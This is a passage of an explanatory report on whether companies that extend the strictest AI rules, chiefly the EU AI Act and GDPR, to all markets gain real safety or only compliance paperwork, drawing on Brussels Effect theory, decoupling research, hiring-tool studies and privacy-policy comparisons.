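# Does following the strictest AI rules everywhere make companies safer, or only add paperwork?

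## What convergence on the strictest rules means, and how safety differs from documentation

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) in several countries face different rules in each. Some simplify by applying the strictest rules, usually the European Union's, to all their business. This may make their products safer for people outside Europe, or it may mostly produce more compliance documents. Much depends on which measures a company extends to other countries.

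A US company with customers in Munich and Ohio might sell software that scores job applicants' résumés against a job description and gives recruiters a ranked list. The EU AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, classes many such tools as "high-risk". Morgan Lewis' *Changes to EU AI Act Deadlines* (2026) explains that they stay in that class even though the EU has postponed the duties that come with it. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* lists those duties. Some change the product or how people use it, since the vendor must manage risks and data quality, keep logs, and let a human oversee the tool. Others require documents, such as technical documentation and written instructions for the customer.

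The Act does not cover an Ohio employer who fills an Ohio job from local applicants, so the company must decide whether to give its American customers the European safeguards, the European documents, both or neither.

Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, written before the Act passed, considers a developer much like this one. It predicts that the developer might keep performance logs for every system it builds, since logging is easy to apply everywhere once it exists. But human oversight and active quality management cost money for each system, so many companies may not provide them outside the EU, and a system used in Ohio might have logs but no human reviewer.

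The evidence from real vendors is less clear. Workday, an American maker of personnel software, says it assesses its AI systems against "EU-inspired criteria" before and after launch. That sounds like one process for all customers, though Workday makes no explicit promise to those in the United States. Its competitor Eightfold says it set up a dedicated team to produce the documents the Act requires, and also describes outside bias audits and a human who makes the final decision. Because both accounts are marketing, they are weak evidence of what happens to an applicant in Ohio, though decent evidence of what buyers want to hear.

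### EU rules by law, by choice and by imitation

*Convergence on the strictest regime* means that companies in many countries adopt the rules of the most demanding jurisdiction, even where no law obliges them to. Most writing on the subject concerns the EU and uses the term "Brussels Effect", coined by the legal scholar Anu Bradford. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that EU standards become entrenched abroad without treaties or other nations' cooperation. The independent scholar Graham Greenleaf observes in *EU AI Act* that people now use the term rather loosely, which matters here because it then covers both companies that must follow EU rules and companies that choose to.

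Some EU law binds foreign companies. *Article 2* of the EU AI Act covers companies that put an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based, and foreign companies whose system's output is used in the EU. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* points out that a US employer that runs the screening tool on candidates based in the EU may therefore come under the Act. Such an employer complies because the law requires it, so its compliance isn't evidence of convergence.

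The *de facto* Brussels Effect occurs when companies choose, for business reasons, to apply EU rules outside the EU. According to Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, firms adopt EU standards to enter a large market, then often keep them elsewhere to avoid the cost of complying with several regimes. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, call this "non-differentiation" and expect it only for some products and some requirements, depending on market conditions. A company can instead *geofence*, giving users a different product or level of protection depending on their country.

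Finally, other governments copy EU law. This is the *de jure* Brussels Effect, and it turns the company's choice back into a legal duty, owed this time to a national regulator. (Greenleaf counts a further channel, in which EU policies enter international agreements and technical standards.)

Whether following the strictest rules everywhere makes companies safer is a question about the de facto effect, where we should expect rules to achieve the least. A regulator can enforce EU law against the foreign firms it covers, and usually a copied law as well. But no regulator enforces the European rules that the screening tool's vendor has volunteered to follow in its Ohio version. Brookings expects companies to be less scrupulous about data and testing in this situation.

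### The rules in question

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's privacy law and has applied since May 2018. It covers organisations in the EU and foreign ones that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour, as lawyers explain in *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope, Part 2* (2024). It requires a legal ground, such as consent, for handling personal data, and requires companies to design products with privacy in mind. Brookings gives the consent requests that now appear on websites around the world as its example of the de facto effect.

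The EU AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few uses, and for high-risk ones it places duties on both the vendor and the business that uses the system. *What the EU AI Act Means for Staffing Businesses*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, stresses this shared responsibility to recruiters who hope to leave compliance to their supplier. For chatbots and AI-generated content, the Act mostly requires disclosure, according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*. It also covers the makers of general-purpose models, the large models that can do many different tasks.

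The Code of Practice is a voluntary EU code from 2025 that makers of general-purpose models can use to show they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models, roughly those trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates such models, the chapter's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Signatories must write a *safety framework* (a policy for testing for and limiting severe risks), carry it out, and report on their models and on serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises them.

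SB 53, a California law, took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and take in over $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and report critical incidents to the state. A developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

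The Code and SB 53 do not apply to the résumé screener, whose vendor is unlikely to train models of that size. They matter because they raise the same problem at higher stakes and SB 53 makes a company's own document legally binding.

### From a rule to less harm

*Paper compliance* means producing the documents, policies and roles that a rule calls for without changing what the company or its product does. *Safety in practice* is what the company and its systems do, including the tests it runs, the safeguards that work, the releases it delays and the harms it avoids. Documents can support safety, since a recruiter can hardly oversee a tool whose limits nobody has written down. But outsiders can count documents far more easily than observe conduct, so a lot of what looks like evidence about safety is evidence about documents.

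It helps to lay the hoped-for effect out as a chain of four steps:

rule → document → changed practice → less harm

The law requires human oversight of the screening tool, so the vendor writes instructions telling recruiters to review the ranking before they reject anybody. Recruiters do review it, and sometimes overrule it. As a result, fewer qualified people lose an interview because of their race or sex. Any of these steps can fail to lead to the next.

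New York City's experience shows that a rule can fail even to generate much paperwork. Since July 2023, the city's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year, post it publicly and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for these documents at 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. The investigators could not tell how many of the other employers broke the law, because it applies only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. Some may not use such tools. Others may have commissioned an audit but not published it, since publishing a bad result could invite a discrimination claim. *Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concludes that the law failed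 to create an effective auditing regime.

A researcher can test for convergence by checking whether a company's compliance documents exist, how complete they are, and whether a customer in Ohio gets the same ones as a customer in Munich. To show convergence, the researcher has to find the documents where no law requires them.

At the second arrow, the document exists but nothing else changes. Sociologists call this kind of gap *decoupling*. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two forms. The more familiar is *policy–practice decoupling*, in which an organisation adopts a policy but does not carry it out. For example, a recruiter may be told to review every rejection but accept the ranking because there are 300 applications to get through in an afternoon. Checking the document will not catch this. Eightfold reports that an external auditor confirmed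 that its instructions for customers contain all the required information. That is useful, but it does not show what recruiters do with the instructions.

Evidence of safety would come from what companies do, such as logs of how often recruiters overrule the tool, records of tests the vendor ran before release, or a launch it held back after a bad result. To judge convergence, one would also want to know whether the review step is switched on in places outside the strictest rules, such as Ohio.

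Bromley and Powell think the other form, *means–ends decoupling*, is more common and more consequential. The organisation carries out the practice, but the practice does not produce the intended result. Human review is a good test case because so many employers rely on it. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) mentions a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they do not reject any applicant without human review.

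Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to pick three of five candidates for interview, with or without advice from a simulated AI. Four of the five were equally qualified men, and names and club memberships signalled their race. Without advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the advice strongly favoured one group, they followed it up to 90% of the time. A human made every decision, but this did not stop the AI's bias from affecting the choices. Participants were recruited online and had no real job to fill, so the exact figure may not apply to professional recruiters.

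A study of real recruiters points partly the other way. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters can consult an AI-generated list of candidates before searching the database themselves. They calculated the ratio of women's chance of being contacted to men's, where 1 means parity.

| Who chose the candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
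|---|---|
| AI alone (its top-ranked picks) | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who used the AI list, all contacts | 0.854 |
| – contacts taken from the AI list | 0.791 |
| – contacts found in their own later search | 0.876 |

Human involvement clearly helped, and the last two rows show where. Recruiters who picked from the machine's list did better than the machine but slightly worse than colleagues who had ignored the list. The gain over unaided recruiting came from the search they did afterwards. Wilson and colleagues' participants could only choose among the résumés in front of them. That may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies, although they also differ in other ways (race versus gender, visible versus hidden names). Kaya and Bogers also did not assign vacancies at random. Recruiters decided when to consult the list, and the data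 record who got a message but not who got the job.

So "human oversight" can mean a practice that reduces bias or one that passes it on, and both would satisfy a checklist. Evidence for this last link has to cover outcomes, such as interview rates, complaints or data breaches, and compare them with those of similar companies or products that did not adopt the practice. It also has to show what caused the practice. Jobindex stopped asking new job seekers for their gender in 2021 and gave its recruiters the AI list in 2023, both before the AI Act became law, so it would be wrong to credit the Act for any match between the portal and the Act's ideas about oversight.

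Different kinds of evidence on convergence address different parts of this chain. Theory predicts where the chain will break. Document comparisons and graded assessments of safety frameworks mostly test the first arrow. Website measurements, surveys, the official record and case reports bear mainly on the second, and experiments and outcome studies come closest to testing the third.

### Why the strictest rules need not be the safest

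A rule can be strict without requiring the right thing. New York's hiring law requires an independent auditor, a yearly audit and publication of the results, with penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. But it sets no limit on how much disparity a tool may show, so an employer could publish a very poor result and still comply in full. Illinois will go further than California from 2028 by requiring large AI developers to hire outside auditors every year, but METR notes that these auditors will check whether a developer followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe.

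Even a well-chosen measure can miss the harm that matters. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) warns that conventional fairness audits may overlook a résumé screener's inability to judge candidates competently. A tool that scored people at random would treat men and women alike. The paper recommends requiring evidence of both fairness and competence before anyone deploys such a tool.

Often no single regime is the strictest on every point. California gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, while the shortest deadline in the EU's Code of Practice is two days. But California allows 15 days for most other critical incidents, and the Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. A company that wanted to follow the strictest rule everywhere would have to combine the strictest clauses from each regime.

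In practice, companies are more likely to adopt only the cheap clauses worldwide. Brookings' clearest example of a worldwide effect from the AI Act is the notice telling website visitors that they are talking to a chatbot. Adding it is trivial, and Brookings expects its impact to be relatively minor. The costly requirements, which for the screening tool include a recruiter with time to look beyond the ranked list, are the most likely to be followed only in Europe. Even a company that applies all the rules everywhere may be worse off. Bromley and Powell argue that when it is unclear how a practice contributes to its intended goal, monitoring makes organisations more complex and often diverts resources from their core goals. If preparing a technical file for Ohio takes time away from testing the tool, applicants there could end up less protected under the stricter rules.

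## Theory: when firms apply the strictest rules everywhere, and when they comply only on paper

Two bodies of theory bear on the vendor's choice. Legal and economic writers explain when a company finds one strict rulebook cheaper than several, and they mostly assume that a company that adopts a rule also obeys it. Sociologists of law, drawing on studies of how American employers dealt with American law, explain how a company can adopt a rulebook and change very little. Whether an applicant in Ohio ends up safer depends on whether the vendor adopts the strict rules there and how much it changes its practices as a result.

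### Bradford's five conditions

The economic argument began in the 1990s, when the political scientist David Vogel described how companies that wanted to sell in California had to meet the state's strict environmental and consumer rules. This gave them a reason to apply those rules to everything they made, since making one version is often cheaper than making two. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, extended this "California Effect" to Europe and set out when it should occur. The jurisdiction needs a large market, the capacity to regulate it, and a willingness to impose strict rules. The rules must fall on a target that cannot easily move away, such as consumers rather than capital. It must also be hard for the company to vary its product or conduct between markets.

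Bradford expects most companies to prefer a laxer standard and to comply because they would otherwise lose European customers. A reluctant company will look for the cheapest form of compliance that lets it keep selling in Europe, which will sometimes be paperwork.

Europe's AI market is certainly large enough in absolute terms to make leaving painful for a company. Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU's share of the world market at 15% or more, based on rough estimates from AI spending (about 20%), software (22%) and economic output (15%). This relative size affects which version of a product a company sells elsewhere. At 15%, most customers live outside the EU, so extending a European feature they dislike is expensive.

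They also add a requirement missing from Bradford's list, that sellers must operate internationally. European chemical rules spread because chemical companies sell worldwide, while rules for the metal industry did not because most metal companies are regional. Large multinationals dominate AI as a whole, but many of the uses that the AI Act calls high-risk, such as policing, border control and welfare decisions, are carried out by governments that prefer local suppliers.

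Regulatory capacity means being able to write workable rules and punish those who break them. The EU's record here is mixed. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act required training data to be "free of errors and complete", which is close to impossible for any large dataset. The draft allowed fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover for most breaches, but the Commission expected each member state to hire only between one and 25 extra people to enforce the law. Under the GDPR, the EU's earlier privacy law, Siegmann and Anderljung count about 91 fines in the first year and 990 by the end of 2021. They also cite an Irish civil liberties group's finding that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland, which supervises several of the largest American technology companies, were still unresolved. Weak enforcement matters outside Europe too, because a company that can ignore a rule in the EU has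 no compliant product to sell elsewhere.

Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, doubts that the Act meets the strictness condition, although it seems to, at least when compared with US rules. The EU has limited powers over fundamental rights, so the Act may not be stricter than other countries' laws, and a company that complies with the Act could still fall short elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung need only a weaker version of the condition, in which EU rules are stricter on some points and compatible with foreign rules on the rest. That version is easier to defend, but it means we should expect individual provisions to converge rather than whole laws.

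Consumers are among the least mobile targets of regulation, since people don't move abroad when a chatbot becomes more expensive. Developers can't avoid the Act by moving abroad either, because it covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. But suppliers can choose where and when to launch. The Commission estimated that the draft Act would add 6–10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, and a study it had commissioned put the figure as high as 17%. Siegmann and Anderljung expect some companies to respond by launching elsewhere first and in Europe later.

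Outside the EU, a company's European version competes with products that follow no European rules, so the company will sell that version there only if foreign buyers don't mind the change or value it. Economists call a product a *credence good* if buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it. Siegmann and Anderljung think that some AI systems qualify, especially if quality includes not discriminating. An employer in Ohio that screens applicants with AI, for example, rarely learns how good the rejected ones were, so it may well pay more for a tool with a European compliance mark.

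That gives the vendor a reason to extend the mark, but not necessarily the quality. Under the draft Act, vendors of most high-risk systems could award themselves the mark after an internal assessment. If buyers cannot tell how well the assessment was done, a vendor who did it well and one who did it badly will earn the same premium.

### Where the product splits

The last condition, that the product be hard to divide, causes most of the disagreement about AI. Bradford calls a product non-divisible when making separate versions is legally or technically infeasible, or not worth the money. Software seems easy to divide, since a company can change it for one country with a few lines of code. In 2018, for example, Europe revised its rules on driver assistance, and Tesla responded with a software update that reduced what its Autopilot could do in European cars but not in cars elsewhere.

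Siegmann and Anderljung argue that whether a company applies the strictest rules everywhere depends on how early in development its European and non-European versions have to diverge, or "fork". If a rule affects a model's data or training, a company that wants to avoid the rule in other markets has to pay to train a second model, and it loses some of the economies of scale that make AI profitable. If a rule affects only the interface, or if the company can comply by adjusting or filtering a finished model, a second version costs little. Telling customers apart also costs little, since the company can check their internet addresses or offer the European version only in European app stores.

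They express the company's choice as an inequality. In simplified form, a company gives the rest of the world its European version when

revenue lost abroad + extra running costs abroad < cost of making and maintaining a second version

The comparison leaves out the cost of developing the European version, because the company has already paid it to stay in Europe and would have done so whether or not it used that version elsewhere. A measure that adds little cost per customer is therefore a good candidate for worldwide use, however expensive it was to develop, while one that needs more staff for every new customer is a poor candidate.

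Applied to the 2021 draft, this reasoning produced a forecast for each kind of product.

| Product | Will companies follow EU rules worldwide? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, machinery, toys | Likely, where the rules are new | Makers often sell one product worldwide, and repeating safety studies is expensive |
| General-purpose models | Likely for some | A second round of training costs a great deal |
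| Hiring and worker management | Plausible | Depends on how regional the market is and whether buyers value compliance |
| Biometric identification, legal software | Perhaps | Sellers in controversial fields need to win trust |
| Chatbots and AI-generated content (disclosure only) | Likely for some | Extending a notice is cheap, but so is limiting it to Europe |
| Credit scoring, policing, utilities | Unlikely | Suppliers or rules are mostly regional |
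| Prohibited uses | Mostly unlikely | Companies can simply keep the product out of Europe |

Siegmann and Anderljung are less sure about hiring tools than the table suggests. They list "some worker management systems" among the particularly likely cases in their summary, but say in the detailed discussion that they are unsure. Bad publicity about biased screening pushes vendors towards the stricter standard. However, the traits that predict a good employee may differ between regions, in which case vendors would train separate models anyway.

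Their forecasts for individual requirements are more useful for separating safety from paperwork. They expect documentation to spread, because a company that has written it once can give it to foreign customers, few of whom will object. They expect the same of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity measures, as long as these improve the underlying model without making it worse for foreign buyers. Risk management may also spread. One estimate they quote puts a new quality management system at €193,000–330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain, so most of the early cost is fixed. Human oversight is less likely to spread, since it may require more staff in each market. Rules on training data would favour a single global model unless regulators insist on local data, which would force companies to split their products.

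Some substantive protections should therefore spread along with the documents, if they are built deeply enough into the product. Measures that cost money for each customer, or that a company can switch off by country, are at risk of being dropped where the law doesn't require them. The human reviewer of the résumé rankings is at risk for both reasons.

### The Brookings argument

In *The limited global impact of the EU AI Act*, Brookings doubts that most hiring software is integrated deeply enough to stop companies from running different versions in different markets. It argues that a factory making robotic arms to two standards needs two production lines and two testing procedures, while a software company needs only two workflows, which is a much smaller burden. On this view, the EU's rules for AI in physical products will spread because manufacturers have long preferred to build to one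 standard, but its rules for AI in services such as hiring will spread only where the service runs on an international platform.

On LinkedIn, for example, the algorithms that place job advertisements and suggest candidates learn from the behaviour of one worldwide network of users, so nobody can separate out a European part. Brookings therefore expects changes made for the EU to reach nearly all LinkedIn users. By contrast, a developer that builds résumé screeners for a multinational employer already makes separate models for different job openings, and often for different languages, so it can leave some of them outside the European process without extra engineering.

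Personnel software that one multinational uses in all its offices falls between the two. Brookings does not predict whether the vendor will make the whole product compliant so that clients can use it freely in Europe, or charge more for European use and leave the product unchanged elsewhere.

Siegmann and Anderljung and Brookings both expect medical devices and platforms to follow European rules, and both are unsure about software that a single employer uses. Their forecasts are closer than Crum (2025) suggests in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, which describes Siegmann and Anderljung as particularly confident about the Act's global influence and Brookings as more nuanced. On chatbot notices, Brookings is the more optimistic of the two, since Siegmann and Anderljung note that a company could just as easily show the notice to Europeans alone.

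The Brookings argument is persuasive for the screening tools of 2022, but newer technology complicates it. A vendor no longer has to train a model for each job opening. It can send résumés to a large developer's general-purpose model and build its own product around the answers. Siegmann and Anderljung anticipated this with the example of a company that uses GPT-3 to summarise candidates' answers. If the developer changes the model itself to satisfy the EU, applicants in Ohio get the changed model too, even if their employer doesn't know about the AI Act. CEPA, a Washington think tank that is otherwise sceptical, allows in *Burying the Brussels Effect* that if a few technology giants decide it is cheaper to build once to EU specifications, the companies they deal with further down the chain inherit the requirements.

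The vendor can still easily vary its own layer by region. That layer includes the ranking, the instructions to recruiters and the human review of rejections. A hiring product can therefore follow EU rules worldwide in its underlying layer but only in the EU in the vendor's layer, so whether it follows them worldwide has to be judged layer by layer.

Crum questions more generally whether the Brussels Effect will extend to AI. Its best-known cases in digital markets involved familiar harms, such as invasions of privacy, and a few dominant internet companies. The risks of AI are much less certain, and its market may not become as concentrated. He also reads the Act as still very procedural, with many questions left open. This fits poorly with a theory in which companies copy a clear standard. It also raises the sociologists' concern, because a company that applies procedural rules worldwide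 may adopt the procedures and change nothing else.

### How documents come to count as compliance

The main sociological account comes from Lauren Edelman, who studied how American employers responded to the civil rights laws of the 1960s and later. Edelman argued that the meaning of a law arises partly inside the organisations it regulates, a theory called *legal endogeneity*.

A legislature passes a law that states a goal but is vague about how to meet it, such as a ban on discrimination that doesn't say how an employer can prove its innocence. Employers ask lawyers and personnel managers what to do. These advisers have to make the law workable, and they tend to interpret it in terms of their own concerns, such as avoiding lawsuits and running an efficient office. They recommend visible structures, including grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues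 found in *When organizations rule* that such structures became symbols of compliance, first within organisations. Once most respectable employers have them, judges begin to treat them as evidence that an employer obeys the law, so the managers' interpretation roughly becomes what the law means in practice.

The last stage separates legal endogeneity from ordinary evasion. When a company hides a violation, the law still forbids it. Under legal endogeneity, nobody needs to hide anything. Managers may sincerely believe that the company complies, and they may be right by the standard that courts have come to accept.

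Employment law provides statistical evidence for that stage. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* analyses a representative sample of federal court opinions from the first 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Employers were much more likely to win when judges inferred from an employer's structures that no discrimination took place, without looking at how those structures worked. The result fits the theory, but it does not establish why those employers won. Employers with formal procedures may also have had better lawyers or stronger cases, and written opinions leave out disputes that the parties settled.

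Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, applied the theory to privacy, which brings it much closer to technology companies and the GDPR. He interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives at companies that sell compliance products. He also attended product demonstrations and webinars and read the industry's blogs and literature. He concluded that symbols of compliance, such as staff training, audits and paper trails, are replacing real protection.

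Vague rules make this process easier. European law requires "privacy by design", for example, but an engineer can't tell from the phrase what to build. Waldman found that professionals fill such gaps by treating the law more as a risk to the company (litigation, investigations, bad press) than as protection for users. Clear rules did not necessarily help. Many prescribe a process, and vendors sell software that automatically generates the records. A company could then have a complete record of assessing a product's privacy risks, even though the assessment had no influence on the product.

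Waldman's interviews are good evidence that this happens and of how, but weaker evidence of how often. He was also writing less than two years after the GDPR took effect, when companies were perhaps bound to rush to produce paperwork, and the privacy failures that open his article, such as the Cambridge Analytica scandal at Facebook, partly predate the new laws. He accepts that many privacy professionals work hard to protect consumers, though he thinks they do so against strong pressure. Earlier work by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, which Waldman cites, described leading privacy officers at multinationals who also filled the gaps in the law. The same vagueness lets officers do more or less than the law demands, depending on how conscientious they are.

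The AI Act leaves plenty of such room. The draft said that the person overseeing a high-risk system should "fully understand" what it can and cannot do. No one fully understands a large AI model, so someone will have to decide how much understanding is enough, and the standard could easily become a two-hour online course with a certificate. Much of this work falls to European standards bodies, which turn the Act's general duties into technical specifications. Brookings notes that these bodies have close ties to international ones and that foreign companies will take an active part, which it sees as a limit on Europe's power to set rules alone. By Edelman's argument, this also lets regulated companies shape what counts as compliance before any judge sees a case.

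So far the parallel covers only the early stages. Courts have almost never had to decide whether to accept an AI company's risk file as proof that it manages risk. For AI, the judgment of regulators and large customers may matter most. But a vendor sued in Ohio might also present its European documents to the court as evidence of care, even though no European regulator ever looked at the version used in Ohio. If the court accepted them, the documents would help the vendor more in the United States than the safeguards they describe.

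Bromley and Powell argue that outside pressure on organisations to account for their conduct tends to close the gap between policy and practice, because somebody is checking whether they do what they say. But it often leaves the other form of decoupling, between means and ends, unchanged or makes it worse, because checkers prefer activities they can count. This suggests that a firm applying the same rules everywhere may fail in different ways depending on whether a regulator can inspect it. In Munich, where one can, the recruiter probably does review the rejections, but the review may not help anyone. In Ohio, the vendor has extended the instructions but no European regulator will visit, so the review may not take place at all.

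### A worked example

The following example shows how these incentives combine. An invented company sells the same AI product in one market with strict AI rules and another with lax ones. All figures are fictional and in millions of euros.

| Measure | Cost of extending it to the lax market | Cost of treating the lax market separately | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 0.1 | 0.5 for a separate set | Extend |
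| Safeguard | 10 in lost revenue | 3 for a version without it | Keep it in the strict market |
| Test of the shared model | 10, paid once for both markets | 100 for a second model | Keep one tested model |

The company uses the same documents in both markets because translating and relabelling an existing set is cheaper than writing another. It applies the safeguard, perhaps a review step that slows the product down, only in the strict market. Customers in the lax market would buy 10 million less of the slower product, and the company can avoid that loss by spending 3 million on a version without the step. Customers in both markets get the tested model, because the company has to pay 10 million for the test anyway to sell in the strict market, and offering an untested model in the lax market would mean spending another 100 million to build a second one.

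The last row holds only if the company responds to the test by repairing the model. If the test reveals a fault and the company instead adds a filter that it can switch on by country, the filter is another safeguard, and the calculation in the middle row applies to it. Customers in the lax market then have a model that has been tested but still has a known fault.

Now consider the strict market on its own. The safeguard costs 10 million in lost revenue there too, and the fine for leaving it out is 50 million. A company that cares only about money compares 10 million with the fine multiplied by the chance of detection:

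chance of detection × 50 > 10, so chance of detection > 20%

If the regulator catches one offender in ten, the expected fine is 5 million and the company saves 5 million by breaking the rule. It will still write the documents, because a regulator can discover that one is missing by asking for it. Discovering that a safeguard is idle requires an inspection by someone who understands the product.

The company therefore has documents in both markets, but it has the safeguard in only one market above the 20% threshold and in neither below it. A researcher who compared only the documents would find complete convergence in either case.

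People often confuse what makes a company adopt a safeguard in the strict market with what makes it keep the safeguard in the lax one. In the example, better enforcement determines whether the safeguard exists in the strict market. It has no direct effect in the lax market, even if the chance of detection rises to 100%, because no fine applies there. The company removes the safeguard in the lax market because removal costs 3 million, while keeping it would lose 10 million in revenue. It would keep the safeguard everywhere if engineers had built it so deeply into the product that removing it cost 12 million, or if customers came to value it and the lost revenue fell to 2 million.

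Real companies also worry about their reputation, lawsuits and the opinion of their own staff. If exposure in the strict market cost the invented company 30 million in lost business on top of the fine, the safeguard would pay for itself at a detection rate of 12.5%. Reputation can matter in the lax market too. Siegmann and Anderljung mention that Nestlé was criticized for selling more hazardous products in some developing countries, and they think AI companies may be especially vulnerable to such criticism because journalists and their own employees watch them closely. But this pressure depends on outsiders discovering that the two versions differ, which is harder when the documents look the same.

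### The case for documents

Even documents that a company wrote only because they took little effort can change what it does later, so the first row of the table has some value.

The most important reason is that a document contains promises, which may be enforceable in places where the original rule is not. No European authority can make the screening tool's vendor provide human review in Ohio. But if the vendor falsely tells its Ohio customers that a person reviews every rejection, it has misled American buyers. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive claims and has often done so over privacy policies. The customers may also have a claim under their contract. By copying its European documents, the vendor has allowed American authorities to hold it to a requirement that no American legislature enacted. California deliberately used the same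 mechanism in SB 53.

Written commitments also help employees report problems. Without one, an engineer who thinks a launch is reckless can offer only a professional opinion. If the company's framework says it will complete certain tests before launch, the engineer can point to a date, a missing result and a broken commitment. Journalists and regulators can check that much more easily than they can judge whether a model is dangerous.

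A company that hires people to write, update and answer for the risk file creates a group whose careers depend on the subject being taken seriously. They may ask for tests in order to have something to report, and they may object to signing a statement they believe to be false. Waldman's account is evidence against this, because the people he describes had such jobs and often used them to protect the company. The powers that come with the job probably matter more than its title, such as whether a privacy officer can delay a launch or only receives the plans afterwards and completes a form.

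Siegmann and Anderljung also describe a legal mechanism. If the risk management that the EU requires uncovers a fault in the European version of a product, an American court could reasonably conclude that the company knew, or should have known, about the same fault in the United States. The company might then have to fix it there too, even though no American rule required it to look for the fault. They acknowledge that this could backfire. A company that fears being held responsible for what it learns might separate its European product and its European risk team from the rest of the business, so that the team's findings have little bearing on products sold elsewhere.

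How much this achieves depends on what the documents must contain. A good writer can spend an afternoon completing a form that requires a company to "describe its approach to fairness", but if the form requires the tool's error rates for men and women, somebody has to measure them. The draft Act required some information of this more demanding kind, including accuracy, performance across different groups and likely failures. The company may still ignore the results, but it can no longer say it didn't know about them. If it uses the same document in Ohio, the document will contain facts about the product there too.

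Companies' lawyers will advise them to promise as little as possible. A framework that commits a developer to "appropriate" testing gives regulators, whistleblowers and risk officers almost nothing they can hold the developer to. A vendor can also state that its European commitments apply only to European customers. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law (2019)*, an essay on Edelman's book, treats the conditions under which symbolic structures might be effective as a question for future research. A reasonable guess is that they work when the commitment is specific, when outsiders can read it, and when someone has the power and a reason to enforce it.

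### Predictions that evidence can test

The clearest prediction is that companies extend documents to other countries more readily than costly practices. Researchers can test this directly in privacy law. They can read a company's policies for different countries, as Jens Frankenreiter has done, and can also visit its website from different countries and record what the site does. The theory would be in doubt if companies routinely gave foreigners the expensive protections but not the written policies, or if policies and conduct always spread together.

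The argument about early and late forks predicts that changes to a shared model will reach users everywhere, while notices, filters and review steps will often apply only where the rules require them. AI products that already differ by region provide some evidence, although a company may hold a feature back from Europe for commercial reasons and blame the rules. Testing the predictions for hiring tools and other high-risk systems will have to wait until the postponed duties take effect.

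The 20% threshold is made up, but it illustrates a real relationship. If companies weigh the cost of a safeguard against the chance of being caught without it, unannounced inspections should change their conduct more than requests for paperwork do. Experiments that assign inspections or auditors at random can test this, though most are in industries other than AI. If unannounced inspections made no difference, the theory that companies weigh costs this way would look doubtful.

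Legal endogeneity is harder to test, because a company that has adopted only symbolic measures will usually report that it complies, and may believe it. Interviews and surveys can show whether compliance staff see their task as protecting the public or the company, and whether they have ever stopped a product. Testing the theory's final stage requires decisions by courts and regulators. It would support Edelman if the AI Office started to accept well-written frameworks without examining the tests behind them, and count against the theory, at least for the largest developers, if the Office rejected polished documents because the practice behind them was poor.

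If the argument for documents is right, specific published commitments should bind companies more tightly than vague ones. Graders can measure how specific a framework is, and case reports can show what happened when keeping a commitment went against the company's interests. The most useful cases are those in which a company wanted to release a model but doing so would have violated its own document. The company might have delayed the release, broken the commitment and faced consequences, or quietly rewritten the document first.

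## Comparisons of company documents across countries

Privacy policies are a good test of the prediction that companies extend documents to other countries more readily than costly protections. Almost every large website publishes one, and companies had to make theirs comply with the GDPR by 25 May 2018. Researchers can compare a company's promises before and after that date, and its promises to people in different countries.

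### Where the GDPR applied

In *We Value Your Privacy … Now Take Some Cookies*, Degeling, Utz and colleagues (2018) followed the 500 most visited websites in each of the EU's then 28 member states, more than 6,500 sites in 24 languages. By the end of May 2018, 84.5% of the sites had a privacy policy, about five percentage points more than in January. Of the sites that already had one, 72.6% updated it close to the deadline. The share of sites with a cookie notice rose from 46.1% to 62.1%.

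Companies had two years to prepare for the GDPR, but more than 60% of the sites did not change their policies in 2016 or 2017, and half made their changes in May 2018. Progress then almost stopped. The law clearly led companies to revise their documents once fines became possible. But the GDPR applied to all of these sites, so their updates are not evidence of convergence.

### One text, two sets of rights

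Frankenreiter (2022), in *Cost-Based California Effects*, looked for convergence in what American websites' privacy policies promised Americans, whom the GDPR generally doesn't protect when they deal with an American company. The study tracked the policies of 693 websites from November 2017 to October 2019, using weekly copies where they existed. Of these websites, 357 were among the most visited in the United States and belonged to companies outside the EU. The other 336 served German or British users and were included for comparison.

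American policies changed too. Between April and July 2018, half of the US sites added enough new text to make up at least 10% of their policy, up from fewer than 6% in the three months from November 2017. But 37% of the US sites added nothing, and the average US policy grew by only 17%, compared with 60% for European ones.

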